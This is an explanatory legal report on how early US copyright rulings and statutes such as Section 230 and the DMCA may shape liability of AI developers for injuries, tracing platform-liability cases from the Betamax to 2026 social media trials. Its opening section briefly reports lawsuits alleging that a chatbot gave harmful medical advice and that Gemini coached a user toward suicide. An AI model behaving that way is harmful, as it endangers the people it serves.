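# How early AI copyright rulings may shape liability for dangerous AI outputs

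## How a copyright ruling can affect a claim about injury

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video (their output) in response to a user's request, or prompt. The companies that build these systems face two large groups of lawsuits in the United States. One group consists of copyright suits by authors, artists, newspapers and record labels, who allege that the companies copied their works to train the systems and that some outputs reproduce those works. *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (Geddes, 2024) counted at least 28 such suits by September 2024.

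The other group concerns safety harm, meaning death, injury, abuse or serious loss to which an AI system's output or action contributed. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), a commentary from the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026. The claimants include a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in the lung, and a father who alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son towards suicide.

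Judges have so far said less about injury claims than about copyright. An August 2026 briefing from the Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence in Health*, described the health-related suits as generally at an early stage, with no findings yet on who was right. Lawyers in the injury cases therefore have a reason to look at AI copyright rulings. How much those rulings can help them depends on some basic legal rules.

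### One's own wrong and someone else's

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrongful act. For example, a person who copies a film and sells the copies infringes copyright directly. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's wrongful act, as when the film's owner sues the website where the copies were sold. With an AI system, it is often unclear which kind applies, because a user typed the prompt but the company's computers made the copy. Either way, copyright owners tend to sue the company, which, as Geddes notes, usually has more money than the user.

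Copyright has two forms of secondary liability. Contributory liability rests on helping or encouraging the wrong, and courts have imposed it on an agency that knowingly advertised infringing works. Vicarious liability rests on control over the wrongdoer and profit from the wrong, so the owner of a concert venue may have to pay when a band performs songs there without permission, even if the owner did not know. Both examples come from the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The Copyright Act sets no standard for either form. Federal judges developed both, drawing on patent law and on the common law, which judges make case by case. In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), the Supreme Court greatly narrowed contributory liability, confining it to companies that induce infringement or sell a service tailored to it.

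Injury law also has secondary liability, but its requirements are different. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, the victim can usually sue the employer. The claim depends on the employment relationship, and the victim does not have to show that the employer profited from the crash.

### What each claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong that harms a person or their property. A common one is negligence, or harm through carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the elements of negligence, which a road accident can illustrate. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty, as motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care. The defendant must have breached that duty, for example by looking at a phone instead of the road. The breach must have caused the injury, so the claim fails if an attentive driver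 would also have hit the pedestrian. Finally, the claimant must have suffered actual damage, such as a broken leg, so a near miss is not enough.

To prove causation, a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two was direct enough. The second requirement, which matters a good deal for chatbots, typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. A family suing over a suicide must prove both, and the defendant will point to other possible causes in the person's life.

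Product liability is a maker's responsibility for injury caused by a defective product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Design defects and failures to warn come up most often in AI cases, and Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* illustrates both with a system that reads MRI scans. If the system changes with experience so that it becomes much worse at spotting certain abnormalities, a patient might allege a design defect. If the maker sells the system without mentioning that it is unreliable on low-resolution images, a patient whose illness it misses might allege a failure to warn.

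A court must first decide whether software is a "product". Many courts used to limit product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs. The Congressional Research Service reports that some have recently extended it to software, at least where the alleged fault lies in a design feature that the developer controls.

A claim for direct copyright infringement is simpler. The owner must show that the defendant copied, adapted, performed or distributed protected expression without permission, but need not show that the defendant was careless or intended to infringe. A songwriter can infringe by subconsciously reproducing a tune heard years before. Geddes explains that the defendant need only have intended to make the copy, so pressing a photocopier's button by accident would not be infringement.

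| | Direct copyright infringement | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Unlicensed copying, adaptation, performance or distribution | Breach of a duty of care | Sale of a defective product |
| Fault | None | Carelessness | None, but there must be a defect |
| Causation | The copying is itself the wrong | From the breach to the injury | From the defect to the injury |
| Actual damage | Unnecessary for statutory damages | Essential | Essential |
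| Money | Statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 a work, up to $150,000 if wilful; or actual damages and profits | Compensation for the harm; punitive damages in extreme cases | Compensation for the harm; punitive damages in extreme cases |
| Source of law | Federal statute | Mostly state law | Mostly state law |

The row on money probably explains more than any other about how the two groups of cases have gone. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, a copyright owner may choose statutory damages, a sum that the court picks from a fixed range, instead of actual losses. The owner then doesn't have to prove any lost sales. An innocent infringer can ask for a lower minimum but still has to pay. If a company copied 100,000 books without permission and has no defence, the ordinary minimum is $75 million and the maximum for wilful infringement is $15 billion. A company facing that range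 may well settle a case it had a fair chance of winning. Injury claimants have no such multiplier, and each family has to prove causation and damage in its own case.

Copyright and negligence law also protect different interests. Copyright protects the owner's economic interest in the market for the work. Courts hearing negligence claims are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost revenue, than injury to people or property. A judge used to one field may therefore not be persuaded by how courts in the other assess harm.

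Copyright law and injury law are most alike in secondary liability. Direct infringement doesn't require fault, but a contributory claim requires proof that the defendant intended its service to be used for infringement. Any court deciding when a company is liable for its users' actions must address what the company knew and intended, whether the users were sharing songs or planning a shooting.

### Fair use

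A defendant who admits copying can still win by showing fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act, which Indiana University South Bend's *Fair use* reprints, lists four factors for the judge to consider.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts favour a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character. Google Books showed snippets of books to help readers find them, which is a different purpose from the books' own. Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince failed this test when a magazine used it to illustrate a story about Prince, because the photograph he had worked from served the same purpose. The second factor is the nature of the work copied, with a novel getting more protection than a table of facts. The third is the amount taken, measured by importance as well as length. Crews writes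 that copying a whole journal article weighs heavily against the user, while a low-resolution thumbnail of a picture may be acceptable. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original. Handing out free copies of a textbook chapter counts against the copier if students would otherwise have paid for it.

Sources disagree about how the fair use factors rank. Brigham Young University's *The Meaning of the Four Fair Use Factors* notes that the fourth is often cited as the most important. Crews finds that claim hard to validate, and Nova Southeastern University tells its staff and students that no factor trumps the others.

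Injury law has no equivalent of the fair use defence, and a finding of fair use would settle very little in an injury case. It would establish that the company was entitled to copy the books it used to train its system. Whether those books were licensed or pirated, the system could be safe or could give a user lethal advice.

### Which rulings a court has to follow

An American court must follow an earlier decision that is binding precedent, and may follow one that is only persuasive precedent if it finds the reasoning convincing. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, explains that the difference depends on which court gave the ruling. The federal system has 94 district courts, where trials take place. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals and a specialised one that hears patent cases among others, and above those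 is the Supreme Court. A regional court of appeals binds the district courts in its own region but not those in other regions. A district court's decision doesn't bind any other court, so if one district judge rules that training an AI system on novels is fair use, a judge in another state is free to disagree.

Each state has its own court system, with its own highest court. Decisions of the federal district courts and courts of appeals do not bind state courts, and the US Supreme Court can overrule them only on questions of federal law.

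Injury claims mostly arise under state law, even when a federal court hears them. The authority for this is *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), a negligence case decided by the U.S. Supreme Court. Tompkins was walking beside a railway line in Pennsylvania at night when something projecting from a passing train, apparently a door, struck him. He sued in a federal court in New York, where the railroad was incorporated, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The railroad argued that Pennsylvania's courts would have treated him as a trespasser, to whom it owed almost no duty. The court of appeals thought this did not matter, because federal judges could determine the general law of negligence for themselves. The Supreme Court reversed. "There is no federal general common law," Justice Louis Brandeis wrote, and neither Congress nor the federal courts could declare one for the states, in torts or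 anything else.

A state judge hearing a claim that a chatbot company was negligent towards a user who died must decide whether, under that state's law, the company owed the user a duty of care and breached it. *Cox v. Sony* interprets the Copyright Act, which is not at issue in such a case, so the judge may borrow from the opinion or ignore it. Even a federal statute is only persuasive authority when a state court decides a dispute under state law, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Procedures, Precedent, and the U.S. Court System*.

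There are two exceptions. Congress can displace state tort law on some subjects, within the limits of its constitutional powers, and the Constitution overrides conflicting state law everywhere. Tone points to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that a state court exercises government power when it applies tort law to punish speech, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the court can do. A Supreme Court ruling on chatbots and free speech would therefore bind a state judge in a negligence case, unlike a ruling on chatbots and copyright.

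### Routes by which a copyright ruling can still matter

A ruling that binds nobody outside copyright can still have effects there. There are five plausible routes, and they differ a lot in strength.

The loosest way a copyright ruling can affect an injury claim is by analogy. A judge with no precedent on chatbots might reason that a company offering a general-purpose chatbot is like a company selling video recorders, which buyers can use lawfully or unlawfully. The other side will reply that the maker of a recorder loses control of it at the sale, while an AI company usually keeps running the system and can block a prompt at any time. Analogies can also run from product liability to copyright. Ben Anderson, in a student note for a New York University law journal, proposes judging AI companies in copyright cases by something close to the design-defect test. Courts would consider whether a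 reasonable alternative design or process would have reduced the infringement.

Shared common-law principles link copyright rulings to injury claims more firmly, because judges drew partly on tort law when they built secondary liability in copyright. Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on those principles in her separate opinion in *Cox*, reprinted by FindLaw. She wanted copyright to keep the rule on aiding and abetting, which covers people who knowingly and culpably help another's wrong succeed. Her example was a person who gives someone a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2026) records that she cited the Restatements of Torts, the institute's influential but not binding summaries of American common law. A state judge in a shooting case could use her passage on aiding and abetting almost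 unchanged. But only one other justice joined her. The majority relied on the court's earlier copyright cases and on patent law, and the more a copyright ruling rests on such sources, the less a tort court can take from it.

Legislation is another route, and the only one of the five that can produce a rule that state judges must follow. After *Cox*, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could define what it means to contribute materially to infringement, or how much knowledge a defendant must have. Such an amendment would apply only to copyright, but legislators can copy a working copyright scheme, such as removal of material on notice, for other kinds of harmful content.

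A copyright ruling can also affect discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Suppose a judge in a copyright case orders an AI company to preserve its users' conversations and hand over a sample, despite objections about privacy. Lawyers for an injured user can cite that order when they ask for similar records, which are more likely to exist because the company had to preserve them. The order can therefore determine whether the user is able to prove a claim, though it has no bearing on who ought to win.

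Finally, a company may change its conduct after a settlement, such as the one Anthropic reached with book authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, even though a settlement sets no precedent. If a company responds to copyright claims by installing a filter that stops its chatbot from reciting song lyrics, a family can argue that it could also have filtered instructions for suicide. The company could reasonably answer that matching text against known lyrics is much easier than recognising a dangerous conversation, but it would still have to explain to a jury why it built only the lyrics filter.

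All five are only possibilities until somebody uses them. Later sections examine whether courts, legislatures and companies have used them, starting with a dispute over home video recorders that the Supreme Court decided in 1984.

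## 1984 to 1998: the video recorder, online forums and two statutes

### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that could tape one television channel while its owner watched another. The studios argued that owners who taped their programmes were infringing copyright, and that Sony was responsible because it sold the machines. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making and selling the Betamax, but nothing from the people doing the taping. The one owner they named as a defendant was a client of their own law firm. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) ended the case in Sony's favour, by five votes to four. (In *Cox v. Sony*, 42 years later, Sony's music business was on the copyright owners' side.)

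Most owners used the machine for time-shifting, which meant recording a programme, watching it once at a better hour and then erasing it. Even in the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines this way at least half the time. Many copyright holders had no objection to home taping. Officials from the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they didn't mind it, and an educational station in Los Angeles allowed at least some taping of 62 of its 107 programmes. Fred Rogers, whose children's show reached more than three million families a day, called home taping a real service to families. Universal and Disney together produced well under 10% of what was on television.

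Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the Copyright Act's silence on secondary liability did not rule it out, because "vicarious liability is imposed in virtually all areas of the law". He used "vicarious" loosely to mean secondary liability in general, and he described contributory infringement as part of the broader problem of deciding when it is just to hold one person accountable for another's actions. This is very helpful to lawyers who want to carry reasoning between copyright and injury law.

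Stevens then took a much narrower approach, adapting a rule from patent law because of its "historic kinship" with copyright. Under the Patent Act, a company can be liable for selling a component especially made for infringing a patent, but not for selling a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". Under Stevens's version, selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if many buyers infringe. He declined to say how much lawful use would be enough, since time-shifting met any standard. Many copyright owners permitted it, and the majority considered it fair use even when the owner did not.

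The patent rule limits a patent holder's monopoly to its own invention. Without it, a patent holder could sue everyone who sold a useful part and so control the market in that part too. Two film studios would likewise have gained control over the sale of video recorders if they had won. A family that wins damages from a chatbot company gains no such control over chatbots, so the main reason for the rule doesn't apply to an injury case. Product liability also has no comparable defence. A carmaker has to pay if the brakes fail, even though cars have many safe and lawful uses.

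Stevens was wary of borrowing rules even between related areas of law. In a footnote he wrote that patent and copyright law "are not identical twins", and he refused to use the test for contributory trademark infringement because trademark law was too different. But his worry about the public losing access to a useful machine also applies to injury cases, because large enough awards could have that effect.

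The facts also helped Sony. Its only contact with Betamax users was at the moment of sale, whereas defendants in earlier cases, such as dance halls that hired bands, had a continuing relationship with the infringer. Sony's instruction booklet warned that unauthorised recording might be illegal, and no evidence showed that its advertising had encouraged the copying at issue. A cautious manufacturer could therefore follow Sony's example by selling a general-purpose machine with a warning and not promoting infringement. The Supreme Court later made such promotion a separate ground of liability in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Online services found Sony's example harder to follow because they dealt with their users every day.

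### The first bulletin board cases

In the early 1990s many people went online by dialling into a company's computer, where they could read and post messages and files on electronic bulletin boards. Courts first had to decide who was responsible for defamatory statements posted there. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for an internet law course, explains the traditional distinction between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a magazine editor, is responsible for a defamatory statement written by someone else, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know of the statement.

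CompuServe offered its subscribers more than 150 forums. An outside firm ran the one on journalism, which carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about the broadcast news business. Its publisher loaded each issue straight onto CompuServe's computers, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In April 1990 *Rumorville* allegedly called a new competitor a "start-up scam" and claimed that one of the people behind it had been "bounced" from an earlier job. The competitor and that person sued CompuServe for libel.

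In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave judgment for CompuServe without a trial. The judge compared the service to a library and held that it could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statements. He relied on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court had struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. *Smith* was a criminal obscenity case, but its rule could also apply to civil libel law because it came from the First Amendment, which limits both.

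After *Cubby*, a cautious company would leave editing to others and wait for complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision as a possible model for other courts. In EFF's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin applied the court's reasoning to services where users post freely, which he said did not include Prodigy, a CompuServe competitor.

Copyright law gave no such protection to a company that didn't know what its users were doing. George Frena ran a small subscription bulletin board in Florida. Users uploaded 170 photographs from fifty issues of *Playboy*, without his knowledge according to *A Speedbump on the Information Superhighway* (Eisenberg, 2013). Frena deleted them as soon as Playboy's lawsuit reached him. He then began monitoring uploads, according to the Japanese legal newsletter article *プレイボーイ事件* ("The Playboy Case") (SOFTIC,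 1995).

A federal district court still found Frena liable in 1993, without a trial. Samson's *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Frena* quotes the court's view that "even an innocent infringer is liable for infringement". The court held him liable for distributing and displaying the copies to the public, so it did not matter who had made them.

After *Frena*, a company could safely accept uploads only if it checked every file before subscribers could see it. A company that carried both gossip and pictures now had a reason to inspect every picture and leave the gossip unread.

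### Why *Stratton Oakmont* penalised moderation

Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears, had at least two million subscribers and marketed itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage on Long Island, of criminal fraud in a share offering. The user called the firm a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, sued Prodigy for libel. (Porush pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.)

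In *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Services Company* (1995), Prodigy relied on *Cubby*, but Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, rejected the comparison. He held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had told the public that it controlled its boards, even likening itself to a newspaper, and because it did exercise some control. Its software screened posts for offensive language, its guidelines prohibited insults and bad taste, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages.

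Ain agreed that most bulletin boards should be treated like bookshops, but thought Prodigy was different because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". He contrasted it with local television stations that apple growers had sued over an episode of *60 Minutes*. Those stations had the contractual right, the equipment and three hours to cut the programme, but they broadcast it unchanged, and the court dismissed the claims against them. The two rulings suggested that a company was less likely to be held liable if it never used its power to edit than if it used that power imperfectly.

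Under *Stratton Oakmont*, a service that deleted 999 of every 1,000 defamatory posts would be the publisher of the one it missed, even if no employee had ever seen it. A service that deleted none would be a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of a particular libel. A cautious company would therefore either stop moderating or read everything, and Prodigy argued that it could not manually review 60,000 messages a day. Ain replied that the market would pay companies for the extra control and the extra risk, citing only a law journal article.

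Prodigy could still have won after the ruling. MediaLawLetter (1995) pointed out that a trial would have to determine whether the accusations were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. The parties settled before trial, in October 1995, while Prodigy was asking the court to reconsider (Digital Media Law Project, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, 2007). The court denied a motion to reopen the matter in December, so the ruling stood (Samson, *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. et al. v. Prodigy Services Company, et al.*).

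### *Netcom* and volitional conduct

The next copyright case began when Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted large parts of the writings of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an internet discussion group. Erlich went online through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 users. The board connected to the internet through Netcom, one of the largest access providers in the United States. Klemesrud's computer automatically stored a copy of each post for three days, and Netcom's stored one for eleven.

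The copyright owners asked both operators to block Erlich. Klemesrud asked the owners to prove that they owned the works, but they refused. Netcom replied that it could not remove Erlich without cutting off all of Klemesrud's users. The owners then sued both operators, alleging every available form of copyright liability.

Judge Whyte (1995), in *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm.*, accepted that Netcom's computers had made copies but held that Netcom was not directly liable for them. Direct infringement requires no fault, he wrote, but there should still be "some element of volition or causation". He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use. If a customer copies a whole novel, the customer has made the copy, and any claim against the owner must be for contributory infringement. Under the plaintiffs' theory, every computer in the world that passed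 on Erlich's messages would have infringed.

"Volition" here means causing the particular copy to be made, and Netcom had only set up a system that treated all messages alike. It does not mean intending to break the law, and Erlich would have infringed even if he had believed he was allowed to post the texts. Whyte could therefore separate the operator from the user without adding a fault requirement to direct infringement. That separation is harder to make with a generative AI system, where the user may type one line and the company's system composes everything that follows.

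Whyte distinguished *Frena* because it concerned distribution and display, while the claim against Netcom was mainly about reproduction. He also doubted that merely having a file on a bulletin board should make the board's operator a direct infringer. EFF, in *Religious Tech. Ctr. v. Netcom On Line Communications Servs*, describes his decision as widely followed.

Netcom still faced a possible trial for contributory infringement. It had received a letter about Erlich on 29 December 1994 and had not looked at his posts. Whyte held that Netcom's failure to cancel the messages would be contributory infringement if it knew or should have known that Erlich was infringing and could easily have stopped them from spreading. He allowed an exception for claims that an operator could not reasonably verify, such as when the user might have a fair use defence.

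The vicarious claim failed because Netcom charged a fixed fee and earned nothing extra from Erlich's posts. The plaintiffs had produced enough evidence to go to trial on the other requirement, the ability to control users. Netcom had suspended accounts more than a thousand times, for offences such as advertising and obscenity. So moderation could count against a company in copyright cases too, though it was not enough for liability here.

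*Frena* had seemed to require providers to screen everything in advance. Instead, a cautious provider now had to read complaints, remove material when a claim looked sound, and avoid charging in a way that tied its income to infringement.

### Section 230

Stevens had written in the Betamax case that Congress, rather than the courts, should normally adapt copyright to new technology. Congress acted first on defamation. In August 1995, less than three months after *Stratton Oakmont*, the House of Representatives approved a proposal by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden to protect online services that moderated content. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. The Digital Media Law Project cites a congressional report stating that the law was meant to overturn the Prodigy decision. Ain's decision bound no other court, and the parties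 had already settled, but it led to a national statute within nine months.

The statute has two main protections. Under the first, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". This removes the distinction *Stratton Oakmont* depended on, since Prodigy would not be the publisher of the Money Talk posts however much it moderated. The second protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material the service considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A user whose post Prodigy deleted would therefore find it hard to sue over the deletion.

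Neither protection requires the service to remove anything, answer complaints or moderate at all. Congress wanted to encourage moderation, but it gave the same protection to companies that did none. Congress did not state explicitly whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a libel. An appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that it could not, and that reading did much to turn Section 230 into near-immunity.

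The protection does not cover information that a service helps create or develop, and this limit matters a great deal for AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Prodigy would therefore have had no protection for an accusation written by its own staff.

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, including tort law. But it does not affect federal criminal law or "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". The text gives no reason for excluding intellectual property. The most likely explanation is that Congress was responding to a libel ruling, and online copyright was already being debated separately. A government task force had published a report on it in 1995, which Whyte cited as uncertain about whether bulletin board operators should be directly liable. Copyright owners,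 who had recently won *Frena*, would also have had a lot to lose from a blanket immunity.

### The DMCA safe harbour

The copyright debate produced the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998. According to Digital Law Online, a treatise on digital information, Congress codified the understanding of providers' liability that had emerged from *Netcom* and similar cases. The Act protects providers when they transmit material, cache it (keep temporary copies to speed up access), host it for users or link to it, with separate conditions for each activity.

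A company that hosts material "at the direction of a user" does not have to pay damages for infringement if it neither knows of the infringement nor is aware of facts that make it apparent. It does not have to monitor its users, but once it learns of infringement, or receives a proper notice from the copyright owner, it must act "expeditiously to remove, or disable access to" the material. It must also register an agent to receive notices and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Whyte had applied the same two elements, profit and control, to Netcom as the test for vicarious liability.

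Users also get some protection. If a user files a counter-notice disputing the claim, the host can restore the material after ten business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for the damage it causes. A host that fails to meet the conditions loses the safe harbour and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, but it is not automatically an infringer.

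| | Section 230 (1996) | DMCA safe harbour for hosts (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims covered | Defamation and other claims that treat the service as publisher of users' material | Copyright infringement |
| Material covered | Information from someone else | Material stored at a user's direction |
| Duty after a complaint | None | Prompt removal |
| Effect of profit | None | Loss of protection if the host profits directly from infringement it can control |
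| Other conditions | None for the main protection | Registered agent; policy against repeat infringers |
| Duty to monitor | None | None |

Suppose a website user posts a photograph copied from a magazine and a false accusation that a neighbour abuses children. If the photographer sends a notice, the website has to remove the picture promptly or risk damages. But it may ignore a far more desperate letter from the neighbour. The neighbour can still sue the person who made the accusation, if that person can be identified.

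One reasonable argument for this difference is that a host can often check a copied photograph against the original but has no good way to find out whether an accusation is true. If it had to remove every disputed post, people could suppress accurate criticism by complaining. But fair use can be just as hard for a host to judge, as Whyte recognised, which weakens the argument. Politics probably mattered too, because film studios and record companies could bargain with internet providers over the DMCA, while future victims of defamation had no trade association to bargain for them.

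Congress designed both statutes for companies that carry other people's material. Section 230 gave platforms near-immunity from claims over suicide or violence, so a platform was better protected against a bereaved family than against a record label. But if a court decides that a chatbot company's own system created the harmful words, Section 230 does not protect the company from the family's claim, and the safe harbour for hosts is unlikely to protect it from the label's.

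## 1997 to 2026: how courts applied the two statutes to internet platforms

### *Zeran* and the end of liability on notice

Section 230 left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a libel. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled that question for most of the country.

In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an ad on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The ad listed a Seattle number for buyers to call and ask for "Ken". The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who used it for his home business and had nothing to do with the shirts. AOL agreed to remove the post, but others replaced it, and by the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly and refusing to publish a retraction.

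The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, ruled for AOL. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protected AOL in either role. He also thought that making services liable for posts they had been notified about would lead them to delete lawful ones, because deletion would nearly always be cheaper than investigating each complaint. Eleven months later, Congress accepted much the same risk of lawful posts being deleted when it passed the DMCA for copyright.

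Judges and scholars still argue about Wilkinson's reading. In *Christopher Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case about scam advertisements on Facebook, Nelson (2024) wrote that Congress had meant to extend the traditional protection of distributors to the internet. That protection would be weaker than what AOL got. The law professor Eric Goldman replied in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that this account of the statute had been debunked countless times.

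### Material contribution

After *Zeran*, a claimant's best argument was that the company had helped create the harmful material. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) set the test for whether a company had done so. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. Two housing groups sued under anti-discrimination laws.

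The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire or the search system built on the answers. A website loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content, and this one had required users to express preferences that were allegedly unlawful. The site kept its protection for the blank "Additional Comments" box, where users wrote whatever they liked. The court explained that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post keeps protection, but one who deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it.

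Roommates.com still won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws didn't cover how people choose roommates to share their own homes. Losing Section 230 protection only means that a company has to answer the claim.

In 2025, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the test further in a case against EZ Lynk. The company ran a kind of app store for car software, including programs that defeat emissions controls. The US government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of those programs before its launch, and the court ruled that the allegation was enough to overcome Section 230 at that stage of the case. Goldman objected in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that every app store works with its developers.

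### Design claims and recommendation systems

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. One of them had just opened Snapchat, which had a filter showing the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users suspected that the app rewarded them for passing 100 miles an hour. Parents sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the claim under Section 230.

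The Ninth Circuit reinstated the parents' lawsuit in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) because they were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have removed the danger without changing or monitoring anyone's messages. The filter would have been just as dangerous even if nobody had sent the picture.

Most design claims are harder to separate from what users post. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. He argued that the app was defective because it had no good way to block an abuser, but the Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2019 because the harm came from the fake profiles. Trial judges still disagree about when a design claim is separate from user content. Goldman describes a 2025 Rhode Island ruling that allowed a design claim against a service for sending anonymous tips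 to the police, after false tips led officers to confront an innocent man. That year, a California judge found that Section 230 was an obstacle to claims that Apple should have built in a detector for known images of child abuse.

Recommendation systems are harder still, because users make the videos but the company decides who sees them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) summarises two 2019 appeals court decisions that protected recommendations, one of them about Facebook suggesting Hamas material. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which the family of an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Before the ruling, Brookings' *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability* called it highly likely that the court would narrow Section 230. Instead, the court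 issued a three-page opinion that left the statute unchanged, because the claim looked likely to fail anyway under *Twitter v. Taamneh*, its same-day decision on aiding terrorism.

The next year the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled against TikTok. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she tried it. As *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* notes, Section 230 covers only information "provided by another information content provider". About eight weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had indicated that a platform arranging other people's posts into a feed may be engaging in its own protected expression. The Third Circuit concluded from this that the feed was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover it. The platforms' trade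 group had argued for that view of feeds in *Moody* to defeat state laws on moderation.

Not all courts have agreed. In New York, survivors of a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 and relatives of the victims sued platforms for recommending extremist material to the gunman. A state appeals court ruled against them, and the case went to the state's highest court. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) records a brief filed there in July 2026.

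### The social media trials of 2026

By 2026 thousands of young people, families, school districts and states were suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over features they called addictive. The plaintiffs followed *Lemmon* and blamed the platforms' design. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the federal cases, went through the features and ruled that Section 230 barred the claims about some of them.

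In the first personal injury trial, a state court jury in Los Angeles awarded $6 million on 25 March 2026 to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and at fault for not warning users. Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June and rejected the companies' Section 230 argument. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

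A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for wilfully violating its consumer protection law, Newsday (2026) reported. The two awards differ in size largely because consumer law sets a penalty for each violation, so the total grows with the number of violations, much as statutory damages in copyright grow with the number of works. The woman in Los Angeles had to prove her own injury, and the jury based her damages on it.

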